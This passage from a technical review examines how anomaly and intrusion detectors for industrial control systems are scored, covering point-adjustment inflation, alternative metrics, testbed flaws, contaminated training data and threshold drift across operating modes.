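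Point adjustment produced the lowest miss rate in the table. If the monitor flags at least one sample of an event, the evaluator treats the whole event as flagged and then counts samples as usual. The drained tank therefore contributes 20 correct samples, although the monitor flagged only 2. This is fairly sensible, since a single alarm can be enough to send someone to look.

The trouble is that luck can supply the one alarm. Suppose a monitor ignores the plant and flags each sample at random with probability $p$. An event of $L$ samples escapes only if all $L$ go unflagged, which has probability $(1-p)^L$, so

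$$P(\text{credit}) = 1 - (1-p)^L$$

| Event length | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples | 1% | 10% |
| 120 samples | 11% | 70% |
| 1,000 samples | 63% | almost 100% |

When a monitor flags any sample in an event, the whole event counts as detected, but each false alarm counts only as the one sample flagged. If 12% of samples are abnormal, events last 1,000 samples and a monitor flags 0.5% of all samples at random, it is credited with detecting 99.3% of abnormal samples. False positives make up only 0.44% of the recording, so precision is 96% and F1 is 98%.

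Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that this happens on the public recordings, where events generally last 100 to 5,000 samples. They compared seven published detectors with three untrained stand-ins: random scores, the size of the raw input, and a neural network with random weights. The table shows F1 on the two water testbeds for the stand-ins and for GDN, the published detector that did best on both.

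| Source of anomaly scores | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, plain | WADI, adjusted | WADI, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Size of the raw input | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |

After adjustment, random numbers get a higher F1 than every published detector on both testbeds. Without adjustment, their F1 is about the same as that of a monitor that alarms all the time, which is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ for a base rate of $\pi$, or 0.22 for SWaT and 0.11 for WADI.

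The untrained network is arguably the more worrying result, because it does well without any adjustment. Its outputs are close to zero whatever the input, so its "reconstruction error" is just the size of the input. That is enough to detect many of the recorded anomalies, which are large excursions. Of the seven published detectors, only GDN clearly beat it on both testbeds, which reflects the test recordings as much as the detectors.

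Kim and colleagues used the test labels to choose every threshold, so 0.969 is the random monitor's score at its best threshold rather than at an arbitrary one. The inflation is also smaller when events are short, as the formula predicts. On server recordings where events average 90 samples, the random monitor scored 0.804, and three of the seven detectors scored higher.

The problem lies more in how detections and false alarms are counted than in the idea that one alarm is enough. After adjustment, a lucky hit on a 1,000-sample event counts as 1,000 correct samples, while a false alarm still counts as one wrong sample. If events and false alarms each count once, the random monitor no longer scores well. SWaT's test recording has about 394,000 normal samples and some 36 attacks. Flagging 0.5% of the recording's samples at random would catch most of the long attacks but also raise nearly 2,000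 false alarms, for a precision below 2%.

A per-event detection rate should still be compared with chance. At one decision every 30 seconds, an hour-long event covers 120 samples, so a random monitor with a false positive rate of 1% catches 70% of such events. A real monitor that catches 80% at the same false positive rate is only slightly better than chance. If half of the random monitor's false positives directly follow another, they form fewer separate runs, and it catches only about 46% of the events. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches at most 11%, which is another reason to fix a tight alarm budget before measuring the detection rate.

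### Metrics that replaced point adjustment

One fix, proposed by Kim and colleagues, is to give an event full credit only if the monitor flags more than K% of it. When they averaged F1 over all values of K on SWaT, a trained network scored 0.88, compared with 0.41 for random numbers. The drawback is that a brief alarm no longer counts, even if it would have been enough warning. The alarm on the drained tank covers 10% of the event, so it fails at any K of 10 or more.

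Enhanced time-series-aware precision and recall (eTaPR) discards an event if the alarms cover too little of it, and discards an alarm if too little of it falls inside an event. It repeats the two checks until nothing changes. Each remaining event gets half its score for being detected and the other half in proportion to how much of it the alarms cover. With a minimum coverage of 20%, the invented monitor gets credit only for the drifting sensor, and its detection rate is about 28%. Long, vague alarms score poorly under this metric, as they should, but so does a monitor that gives one short, timely warning. The evaluator also has to choose the minimums.

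Affiliation metrics, by contrast, give credit for near misses. They divide the timeline into zones, with borders halfway between neighbouring events, and score each alarm by its distance from the event in its zone. They have no parameters to set, and an alarm that begins a minute before the labelled start loses little credit. However, the false alarm at 06:00 falls in the drifting sensor's zone and earns some credit despite being two hours late. When events are rare, the zones are long, and almost any alarm counts as fairly close to an event.

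Paparrizos and colleagues proposed a metric that needs no threshold, the volume under the surface (VUS). It starts from the area under the ROC or precision–recall curve, but blurs the labels so that samples just outside an event count as partly abnormal, then averages the area over many widths of blur. They compared 13 metrics on ten detectors and 900 recordings, and VUS changed least when they added noise or shifted the anomaly scores slightly in time. It is therefore good for comparing models in development, though like other areas under curves it is weak when few alarms are allowed. Ghorbani, Reinders and Tax (2024) add in *PATE* that VUS does not measure how soon the monitor responds after an event starts, and that blurring the labels makes a perfect score impossible.

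Jing and colleagues instead modelled the operator's interest in an alarm. Interest jumps to 1 when the alarm starts, falls gradually towards one half while it continues, and drops to zero over an observation period afterwards. Alarms that recur within that period are merged into one. The evaluator draws one curve for the monitor's alarms and another for the true events, then computes precision and detection rate from the area where the two curves overlap.

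They tested it by starting from a perfect detector on SWaT and adding false samples equal to 1% of the recording, either scattered throughout or confined to the first few hours. The table gives the resulting F1. (TaPR is the predecessor of eTaPR.)

| Metric | Scattered false alarms | Same number in an early burst |
|---|---|---|
| Per sample | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Operator interest | 0.29 | 0.92 |
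| TaPR | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Range-based | 0.02 | 0.02 |

One per cent of this recording is about 4,500 samples, or roughly a thousand false alarms a day if they occur singly. No control room would keep such a monitor, so scores of 0.96 and 0.95 are far too high. The range-based metric rightly gives it a low score, but penalises a burst of false alarms just as heavily, even when an operator could trace the burst to a single cause and then forget it. The operator-interest metric distinguishes single false alarms from such a burst better than the other metrics do.

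The shape of the score's curve is an assumption about how attention behaves, and the default periods depend on the average length of the true events, which nobody knows in advance at a plant. The score also reduces the effect of long events but doesn't remove it. On SWaT, the artificial detector that finds one attack out of about 35 still scores 0.608, while a detector that flags the first sample of every attack and raises no false alarms scores 0.557, even though an operator would want the second one.

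### Testing the metrics on random alarms

Yang and colleagues ran the same test on more than twenty metrics. They generated artificial recordings of 5,000 to 50,000 samples, with 5% to 20% of samples abnormal, and ran three working forecasting models on them. They also produced three kinds of random alarms. A useful metric should score the working models clearly higher than the random alarms. The last column shows how often a working model scores higher than a random alarm set, where 50% would mean that the metric doesn't distinguish between them.

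| Metric | Working models | Random alarms | Working model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per event | 0.393 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Per sample | 0.413 | 0.123 | 100% |
| VUS (precision–recall) | 0.392 | 0.128 | 100% |
| eTaPR | 0.435 | 0.145 | 100% |
| Range-based, early part weighted | 0.528 | 0.156 | 100% |
| Affiliation | 0.853 | 0.675 | 100% |
| Point adjustment with a delay limit | 0.675 | 0.426 | almost 100% |
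| Point adjustment | 0.702 | 0.664 | 78% |
| NAB | 0.646 | 0.491 | 61% |

NAB, the score of the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, rewards earlier alarms more. It performed worst of the scores compared, and its values hardly changed when Yang and colleagues made the alarms progressively less accurate.

Affiliation F1 always distinguished working models from noise, so it can be used to rank monitors. But noise scores 0.675, so a paper that reports an affiliation F1 of 0.7 without a random baseline gives very little evidence that its monitor works.

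If anything, this test understates how much point adjustment can inflate scores. The random alarms flagged about as many samples as were truly abnormal, between 5% and 20% of the recording, so false positives lowered their precision to just over half. Kim and colleagues' random monitor scored 0.97 because a high threshold let only a few alarms through. A metric can therefore appear sound when tested on a random monitor that raises many alarms and still fail on one that raises few.

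Yang and colleagues also ran an "oracle attack", in which a search program that knew the labels adjusted its alarms step by step to raise one metric at a time, while flagging at most 10% of samples. The program scored close to the working models on several metrics, mostly those sensitive to event length or boundaries. This is weaker evidence than the random test, because a program that knows the labels is placing correct alarms and ought to score well. The result is mainly a warning that developers who tune a monitor to one metric may raise its score without improving the monitor.

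### Detection delay

Most of these metrics give little or no weight to when the first alarm comes. In a plant, that timing is often what matters most, because a correct alarm that comes too late to act on is a miss.

The limit is the time the event takes to do damage minus the time the response takes. If draining the tank takes 20 minutes and the operator needs the usual ten to assess the situation and act, the alarm has to come within the first ten. In the invented example it came after 18 minutes, which is too late, but per-event scoring counts it as a success. If the alarm stopped the pump automatically, 18 minutes would be just in time. Whether an alarm counts as a detection or a miss therefore depends on how the plant responds, and a metric computed from the recording alone cannot determine it. A drifting sensor may leave an hour or more for the response, so each kind of event needs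 its own limit.

A delay limit also removes most of the credit a monitor gets for detecting events by chance. With a limit of $k$ samples, a random monitor has only $k$ chances to detect each event, so $k$ replaces $L$ in the formula. At a false positive rate of 1% and a limit of ten samples, it catches 10% of events, however long they last.

Yang and colleagues describe a published version that combines the limit with point adjustment. It credits the whole event if the first alarm is in time and none of it otherwise. On the invented day, this gives a miss rate of 20%, compared with 67% when each event counts once. The limit helps, but because this version still counts samples, the long drift again outweighs the two events that the monitor failed to catch in time.

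Average delay is a poor summary because it leaves out missed events. The invented monitor's average is 13 minutes over the two events it detected, but it would have improved to 8 minutes if the monitor had also missed the drained tank. It is safer to report the share of all events, including missed ones, that the monitor detected within each of several time limits. Here it detected none within 5 minutes, one in three within 10 and two in three within 20.

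Alarms before the labelled start are harder to judge. Ghorbani and colleagues give them partial credit, but only if the monitor also flags the event itself. This makes sense for a bearing that wears out gradually, where the label may be late, but less sense for an attack, because sensor data can't reflect a manipulation that hasn't begun. Crediting an alarm before an attack would reward coincidence unless the attacker's preparations had already disturbed the process.

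### Different metrics, different winners

The choice of metric matters less when one monitor is clearly better than the rest. On SWaT, Jing and colleagues compared three forecasting models under seven metrics, and the simple linear model DLinear came first under all of them, with an F1 between 0.89 and 0.98. On two sets of spacecraft recordings, where the models were closer, the top model depended on the metric. Metrics that count samples ranked a larger network called TimesNet first, because it found more abnormal samples, although it also scattered more false alarms. The range-based, TaPR and operator-interest metrics ranked DLinear first.

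Range-based F1 and per-sample F1 lead to different conclusions about which reconstruction-based monitors, such as autoencoders, are best for industrial control. Per-sample F1 is inadequate for choosing a monitor for practical use because it doesn't measure the number of separate false alarms or the speed of detection. The type of network and its settings make comparatively little difference, and the networks in published work are often larger than they need to be. A developer may gain more from changing what the evaluation measures than from changing the model.

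Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University give an extreme example in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*. Their monitor works on discrete states, so they had to sort continuous readings, such as temperatures and tank levels, into bins. They tried several sorting methods and graded the resulting monitors, two of which appear in the table. F0.1 is a variant of F1 that weights precision far more heavily than detection rate.

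| Metric | Quantile bins | k-means bins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Precision, per sample | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Detection rate, per sample | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| F1, per sample | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| F1, eTaPR | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| F0.1, per sample | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| F0.1, eTaPR | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The monitor with quantile bins rarely raises an alarm, and the few alarms it does raise are mostly right. It has the higher accuracy and precision, but the share of abnormal samples it detects rounds to zero at two decimal places. The two versions of F0.1 give precision and detection the same relative weights, yet they rank the monitors in opposite orders because they are based on different counts. Neither monitor performs well, and rankings probably differ more between metrics for weak monitors than for strong ones.

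Even a suitable metric can hide differences between attacks if it averages over all events. *Poster* (2026) is a short comparison of four industrial intrusion detectors, two that monitor network traffic and two that monitor the physical process. It breaks down eTaPR's detection rate by attack technique and finds that performance varies with the type of attack. An operator concerned mainly about falsified sensor readings needs the detection rate for those attacks. Shi and colleagues likewise supplement their per-sample results with an area under the curve for each attack, which shows whether a monitor separates most attacks from normal data or only a few.

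*On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) systematically surveys the field and lists evaluation methods among five problems that hold it back. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of industrial test data and how researchers use it, finds that many papers still report accuracy even though their data is heavily unbalanced. It recommends reporting detection delay, false alarms per unit of time and alerts per event, but finds that few papers give any of them. An operator could work with three figures: the share of events caught before the deadline for each kind of event, the alarm budget that applied, and the share that random alarms would have caught at the same budget.

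## Do the public test sets measure what a plant needs?

A published error rate describes how a monitor performed on one recording. Whether the rate holds at a working plant depends on how researchers made the recording and how much of it they used to build and tune the monitor.

### Three testbeds and their recordings

SWaT takes water through intake, chemical dosing, filtration, dechlorination, inorganic purification and disposal, with one controller for each stage. *[SoK] Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) describes the plant's dataset, which includes every reading at one-second intervals. Researchers attacked the plant from between the controllers and the supervisory computer, for example by shutting down a pump. They staged each of the 36 attacks only once. One lasted about ten hours and supplies 63% of the attack samples,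 while the others average about ten minutes.

HAI has more attacks than SWaT or WADI, but its attacks are much shorter. The version that Shi and colleagues used has 79 variables and 50 attack intervals across five test recordings. The HAI durations in the table assume one reading per second.

| | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Small water treatment plant | Small water distribution network | Turbine, boiler and water treatment rig, joined by a simulator |
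| Variables | 51 | 123 | 79 |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 14 days | about 11 days |
| Attacked operation | 4 days | 2 days | about 5 days |
| Attacks | 36 | 15 | 50 |
| Average attack | 25 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Abnormal share of test samples | 12% | 6–7% | 2–4% |

If a plant runs abnormally for one hour a year, about 0.01% of its samples are abnormal, roughly a thousandth of the proportion in SWaT. SWaT also had nine attacks a day, which may have left the process little time to settle between them.

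### Easy anomalies and uncertain labels

Some recorded anomalies are so large that a monitor needs no learning to find them. According to *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sehili and Zhang, 2023), Wu and Keogh showed that on many popular test sets, a single line of code, such as one that computes the difference between two consecutive readings, could match the best published results. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an equally simple rule as the minimum that any advanced method should beat. The rule flags a sample if any sensor's reading falls outside its range in the training data.

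On SWaT, Lamberts and colleagues compared a minimal baseline, a set of simple limit checks, with four more elaborate detectors, including a neural network. The limit checks had the best F1 under eTaPR, which penalises stray and overlong alarms.

Limit checks still miss attacks such as the frozen tank level. A high average score may therefore come mostly from the attacks that are easiest to find. An operator would learn more from the detection rate on the attacks that limit checks miss.

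The labels are also uncertain, so the scores computed from them are less exact than they look. *The Elephant in the Room*, a 2024 benchmark study by Liu and Paparrizos, includes a recording where one spike is labelled an anomaly and a similar later spike is not. On testbeds, the main problem is timing, because a label shows when the attacker acted, but water takes time to respond and recover. Lamberts and colleagues note that the effects of a SWaT attack may appear some time after it starts and continue after it ends.

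Suppose a label runs from 10:00 to 10:20, but the tank level is abnormal from 10:05 to 10:40. A monitor that flags exactly the abnormal period gets a detection rate of 75% and a precision of 43%, although an operator would see no mistake in what it flagged.

### Normal data that changes before the test

On SWaT, normal operation stops resembling the training data within days. Shi and colleagues set the threshold for each of five detectors at the 99th percentile of its scores on normal training data, so about 1% of normal test samples should have raised an alarm. Four detectors flagged 78% to 80% of those samples. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. The physical cause isn't clear from the scores alone, but the size of the shift depends on the detector as well as the plant.

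Measures that don't fix a threshold, such as ROC-AUC, hide this failure. NSIBF, one of the four detectors, combines a neural network with a Bayesian filter and has a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.836. With the threshold from the training data, it detects 94% of attack samples but also flags 80% of normal ones. At SWaT's base rate, its precision would be about 14%, hardly better than the 12% from flagging every sample.

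Choosing the threshold on the test set also hides the failure. Sarfraz and colleagues, for example, try every threshold against the test labels and report the highest F1. This is fair for comparing how well two models could separate the classes, since both thresholds are chosen the same way, but it poorly predicts how a model would perform for an operator, who has no such labels.

Updating the threshold from recent data can reduce false alarms. When Shi and colleagues reset NSIBF's threshold every hour using roughly the preceding 12 hours of data, its false positive rate fell to 3.3% and it still detected 71% of attack samples. The same method worked badly for GDN, a graph network that forecasts each sensor's readings from those of related sensors. Its false positive rate stayed at 10.4%, and it detected only 16% of attack samples.

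### Attacks withheld from training

Monitors that train on labelled attacks can get high scores by memorising those attacks. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the monitors' performance this explains. They used a recording of 274,628 network packets from a miniature gas pipeline with a pump, a valve and a pressure sensor. About 22% of the packets belong to attacks, which span 35 types in seven categories.

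The usual evaluation shuffles the packets and splits them at random, so every type of attack occurs in both the training and the test data. Kus and colleagues instead did the following:

1. Split the data into five parts, and use four for training and one for testing.
2. Choose one category of attack, remove every example of it from the training data, and add those examples to the test data.
3. Train the classifier on what remains, and measure the share of the withheld category that it flags.
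4. Repeat for every category and every choice of test part, then do the same with each of the 35 types.

The experiment used three classifiers that had scored well in earlier work: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. The random forest's detection rate for falsified parameter commands, such as a changed pressure target, fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. The recurrent network's rate for falsified state commands fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. The abstract gives slightly higher rates, 3.2% to 14.7%, for the attacks whose detection fell most. Precision barely changed, so reporting only precision would have hidden these drops.

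Leaving a type of attack out of the training data hurt detection of some types more than others. The random forest and the recurrent network still caught practically all attacks that used abnormal function codes, probably because other attacks in the training data used codes that never occur in normal traffic. The results for false pressure readings show more clearly what the classifiers had learned. Two types of attack send absurd values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and a third sends ordinary ones such as 7.52. All three classifiers did much worse on the third type when it was missing from the training data.

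This result comes from one small installation and three classifiers, all trained on attacks, though Raman and colleagues saw a similar failure on SWaT with a network trained on labelled attacks. A monitor that trains only on normal data has no attacks to memorise, so the collapse doesn't directly apply to it. But a developer who picks features or settings after seeing the test attacks probably gets a weaker form of the same advantage, whatever the monitor trains on.

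### Evaluation practice up to 2021, and what curation changed

Lamberts and colleagues surveyed 609 papers, published up to 2021, that each proposed an intrusion detector for industrial systems. The papers used 1.3 datasets on average, and 509 of them used exactly one. Only a third used any public dataset, although public datasets made up 55% of those used in 2021. On average, a paper compared its detector with 0.5 others, although shared datasets and metrics would have allowed at least six comparisons.

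The survey counted 186 different metrics, and 157 papers gave no quantitative results. Lamberts and colleagues ran five published detectors on SWaT to see how much the choice of metric matters. One neural network had a very low per-sample detection rate because it missed the ten-hour attack, though it found most of the other attacks. Another detector ranked first on many metrics, but it looked like the least usable of the five when they plotted its alarms, because it raised so many brief false alarms.

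Researchers in this period also repeatedly found that simple methods rival deep networks. Sehili and Zhang report that PCA with basic pre- and post-processing outperforms many recent deep models on popular test sets. Sarfraz and colleagues replaced trained deep models with linear approximations of them, which performed about as well. On these recordings, the deep models apparently learn little more than a linear boundary between normal and abnormal data. The cause may be easy test sets as much as weak models, so a plant with harder anomalies could still benefit from a more complex model.

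Later curation fixed some of this. Liu and Paparrizos collected 40 datasets and had four people inspect the recordings for flaws. They also ran many detectors on each one to check its labels. If no detector could find a labelled anomaly, they looked for the reason, then extended the label, cut the recording or discarded it. They kept 1,070 recordings, including two of the four multi-sensor recordings from SWaT but none from HAI. They reserved 15% of the data for tuning, so developers don't have to tune on the recordings used for ranking.

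Simple methods still did well on the cleaned data. A version of PCA came first on single-sensor recordings. PCA also ranked in the top three on multi-sensor recordings, along with two neural networks, one of them a plain convolutional network. Labeling errors therefore can't fully explain why simple methods are competitive.

The curated test sets still don't resemble data from a working plant. In the SWaT recordings that Liu and Paparrizos kept, 12.7% of samples are abnormal. Their preferred metric averages over thresholds, so it doesn't test whether a threshold set in advance would work. Checking labels with existing detectors also probably favours anomalies that those detectors can already find.

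### Anomalies hidden in the training data

Most monitors are trained on data that someone has declared normal. Sehili and Zhang point out that even for the public test sets, researchers assume the data is normal based on the publishers' descriptions. That assumption is less reliable at a plant, where a sticking valve may have gone unnoticed for months.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect of such contamination. They trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data, then trained them again after adding attack samples labelled "normal", numbering from 1% to 10% of the normal training samples. They set each threshold on clean labelled data and tested on clean data. The table shows F1 for some of the detectors, and the last column gives the largest drop under any kind or amount of contamination tested.

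| Detector | Clean training data | 1% random attack samples | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | close to clean | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | close to clean | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | close to clean | 0.000 |

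One per cent, or about an hour and 40 minutes in a week of data, was enough to cut four of the five best detectors to around half their F1 or less. The angle-based detector ended up not far above 0.22, the F1 a detector would get by raising the alarm constantly. But small random disturbances to the normal readings did almost no harm.

The nearest-neighbours method scores a sample by its distance to similar training samples. If the training data include a few samples from an attack, later samples from that attack have close neighbours and look normal. A few odd samples can hardly change PCA's directions, because those depend on all the training data.

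The experiment probably exaggerates the effect for an attack that is new to the plant. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that they split the samples at random for every detector except the recurrent autoencoder, so neighbouring seconds can fall on both sides of the split. The injected samples therefore came from the same attacks as the test samples, and were often close to them in time. The experiment is still a good model of a recurring fault that nobody noticed the first time. The split may also inflate the clean scores, because for about nine in ten normal test samples, the training portion included a sample from the second before or after.

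An operator who can't vouch for the training data has a good reason to prefer PCA here. Its F1 on clean data is 0.07 lower than the recurrent autoencoder's, but it trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the autoencoder.

### Better predictions without better detection

Developers without labelled attacks often judge a model by how well it predicts normal data. Shi and colleagues tested whether that is a safe guide, as part of a workflow for finding out why a detector fails. They convert the residuals $r_t$ of any detector into a single score,

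$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_t - \mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(r_t - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average residual on normal data and $\Sigma_0$ describes how the residuals of different sensors usually vary together. An error counts for more if that combination of sensors is normally steady. Together, $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the reference for what is normal.

The workflow first checks whether the reference still fits, then whether attacks score higher than normal samples, and finally whether the threshold keeps its intended false positive rate. Shi and colleagues applied it to five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, for a total of 15 detector-dataset pairs. They checked the reference without attack labels, looking only at whether scores stayed high for most of the recording.

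Updating the reference with recent data, except when alarms were frequent, raised the ROC-AUC of three detectors on WADI by 0.20 to 0.34 but slightly lowered it for all five detectors on HAI. On SWaT, GeCo's ROC-AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518, probably because the updates added data from the ten-hour attack to the reference for normal operation. Across all detector-dataset pairs, the average ROC-AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates for every pair, and 0.809 with updates only for the pairs selected by the check. But the check used the entire recording, so an operator could not have made the same choice in advance.

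The test of prediction quality involved only GDN on HAI. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable layer to the network and trained it on normal data, which cut the mean squared prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. They then measured the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Reference | Original model | Model with better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted to each model's own residuals | 67.1% | 50.4% |
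| Original model's reference for both | 67.1% | 72.1% |

Whether the better predictor detects more or fewer attacks therefore depends on a setting that many papers would not mention. One plausible explanation is that errors are measured relative to the model's typical error in training, so an ordinary change in the plant looks larger when the training error is smaller. If a sensor's typical error falls from 10 mm to 7 mm, a harmless drift of 21 mm goes from about two typical errors to three. Shi and colleagues found signs of this in two of the five HAI test recordings but did not isolate the cause. One detector on one dataset can't show how common the reversal is, but it does show that prediction error can't replace testing on attacks.

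### The case for the test sets

SWaT and WADI are useful because they record real pumps, valves and sensor noise, including during tests that a working waterworks would not allow, such as repeatedly draining its tanks. Simulators such as the Tennessee Eastman process can generate far more faults, but they have their own limits. The SWaT and WADI data is also open to anyone who accepts the terms of access, so critics could rerun published detectors and find most of the flaws. Private recordings may be more realistic, but outsiders can't check results on them.

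Public data doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the work. Kus and colleagues contacted the developers of four more detectors and received one reply, a refusal. They then tried to rebuild the detectors from the papers and could not reproduce the results.

Sehili and Zhang defend the high share of anomalies in the public test sets, which Wu and Keogh had listed as a flaw. They argue that comparing monitors requires many events, preferably of different kinds. A plant with one anomalous hour a year would take 36 years to produce as many events as SWaT recorded in four days. The argument is largely right, because an engineer can use the detection rate and the false positive rate to recalculate precision for a real plant's base rate.

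The test sets contain too few attacks for more than coarse comparisons. If a monitor catches 80% of SWaT's 36 attacks, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, even if those attacks are a fair sample of what a plant might face. With WADI's 15 attacks, it is about 20 points. SWaT's designers staged each attack only once, so Lamberts and colleagues consider the recording nearly useless for measuring how reliably a monitor detects any particular kind of attack.

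The most useful results from these test sets are large differences between monitors tested on the same recording with thresholds fixed beforehand. The false positive rate is the result least likely to carry over to another plant, since even on a single testbed a target rate of 1% became an actual rate of 80% within days. It is also the one an operator can measure on the plant's own normal data, without staging attacks.

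## How do error rates move when operating conditions change?

A monitor's error rates depend on the operating conditions in which they are measured. The alarm threshold stays fixed, but the residuals change when the plant runs at a different load, makes a different product or has a valve that has aged. Most such changes are smaller than the shift that caused four detectors to fail on SWaT, and their effects are harder to notice.

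### A fixed threshold and a moving residual

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when one residual is too high, and the residual follows a bell curve. Its false positive rate $f$ and detection rate $d$ are then

$$f = Q\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d = Q\left(\frac{\tau-\mu-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve above $z$, $\tau$ is the threshold, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the residual in normal operation, and $\delta$ is the amount that a fault adds. At calibration $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, so a threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. The fault in the table adds 4, and the monitor makes 2,880 decisions a day.

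| Conditions | Threshold | False positive rate | False alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 3.09 | 0.1% | 3 a day | 82% |
| Mean up by 1 | 3.09 | 1.8% | 53 a day | 97% |
| Mean down by 1 | 3.09 | 0.002% | 2 a month | 46% |
| Spread 50% wider | 3.09 | 2.0% | 57 a day | 73% |
| Mean up by 1, threshold raised | 4.09 | 0.1% | 3 a day | 82% |
| Original conditions, threshold still raised | 4.09 | 0.002% | 2 a month | 46% |
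| Spread 50% wider, threshold raised | 4.64 | 0.1% | 3 a day | 34% |

When the mean rises by one standard deviation, false alarms increase 18-fold. The fault also becomes easier to detect, so measuring only the detection rate would show an improvement.

Raising the threshold to 4.09 brings false alarms back within budget and has no drawback as long as the mean stays high. But when the plant returns to its earlier state, the monitor misses 54% of abnormal samples. With a single threshold, a plant that alternates between the two states will have either 53 false alarms a day in one state or a 54% miss rate in the other.

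A wider spread is worse because it raises both false alarms and missed detections, and bringing false alarms back within budget leaves only 34% of faults detected. Many monitors score a residual by its size and ignore its sign. In these monitors, a shift in either direction raises false alarms and makes a fault that pushes the residual the opposite way harder to detect.

### Load, season, product and mode

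Changes in load and season mainly raise the false alarm rate, because the model has to predict readings in a range that was rare in its training data. They cause missed detections indirectly, when engineers set a single year-round threshold high enough to limit false alarms in the noisiest weeks.

Some changes in load do not follow a calendar pattern. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) runs a change detector on demand records from PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. On 5 April 2020, the detector raised an alarm that dated a 3.9-gigawatt drop in demand to 9 March. A monitor that waited for this alarm before recalibrating would have used an outdated reference for almost four weeks. In nine test years of New England records, 8 of 11 alarms dated a change to within days of a documented storm.

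Not every change in operating conditions raises error rates. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for learned grid protection, includes cases that appear only in the evaluation. For fault detection, balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal cases left unflagged, stayed around 0.99 on some grids and between 0.87 and 0.89 on another. The miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 2% at a balanced accuracy of 0.99, and to 24% at 0.88. Balanced accuracy does not show how much of that total is missed faults and how much is false alarms.

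The effects of changes can also compound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested neural networks that calculate power flows. These networks are not monitors, but they face the same changes. Their results were physically consistent least often when the season and the grid's layout changed together.

A change of product or operating mode is like a large, sudden change of load. The Tennessee Eastman simulator has six modes, which differ in production rate and the ratio of its two products. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) warns that a model trained on five of them may fail on the sixth. Fernandes Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport*, compared detectors within each mode, but by ROC-AUC, which does not use a fixed threshold.

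*Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for multimode dynamic process monitoring* (2022) gives separate error rates for a real plant. It covers three operating modes of the coal-grinding system at a 1,030-megawatt power station in China. The monitor extracts slowly changing features from the sensor readings and computes several scores from them. T² measures how far the plant is from its usual operating point, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how badly the model predicts the next readings. The table shows results for a monitor trained only on the third mode.

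| Tested in | Normal samples | False positive rate, T² | False positive rate, SPE | Detection rate, T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 3 | 985 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Mode 1 | 698 | 66% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| Mode 2 | 1,252 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The detection rate hardly changes, so it isn't enough to judge how well the monitor transfers. T² fails because a new mode is, almost by definition, an unusual operating point. SPE still works, probably because the relations between the sensors stayed much the same. But SPE isn't always reliable after a mode change. On a simulated water heater, moving a monitor from the third mode to the second raised its SPE false positive rate from 8% to 74%, and T² flagged every sample, normal or faulty.

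A monitor can have a high false positive rate even without a change of mode. One trained on 540 samples from the coal plant's second mode had a T² false positive rate of 49% in that same mode.

### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

Start-up and shutdown tend to increase both false alarms and missed detections. Readings move quickly through states that are scarce in the training data, and the usual relations between sensors break down temporarily because some parts of the plant respond later than others. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) explains that data from a transition mix the old normal pattern with the new one, and that a real anomaly can look like this mixture. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that in wind turbines, switching between shutdown and normal running produces isolated outliers, and deliberate limits on output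 also appear as anomalies. Operators who mute a monitor during start-up avoid false alarms but increase missed detections.

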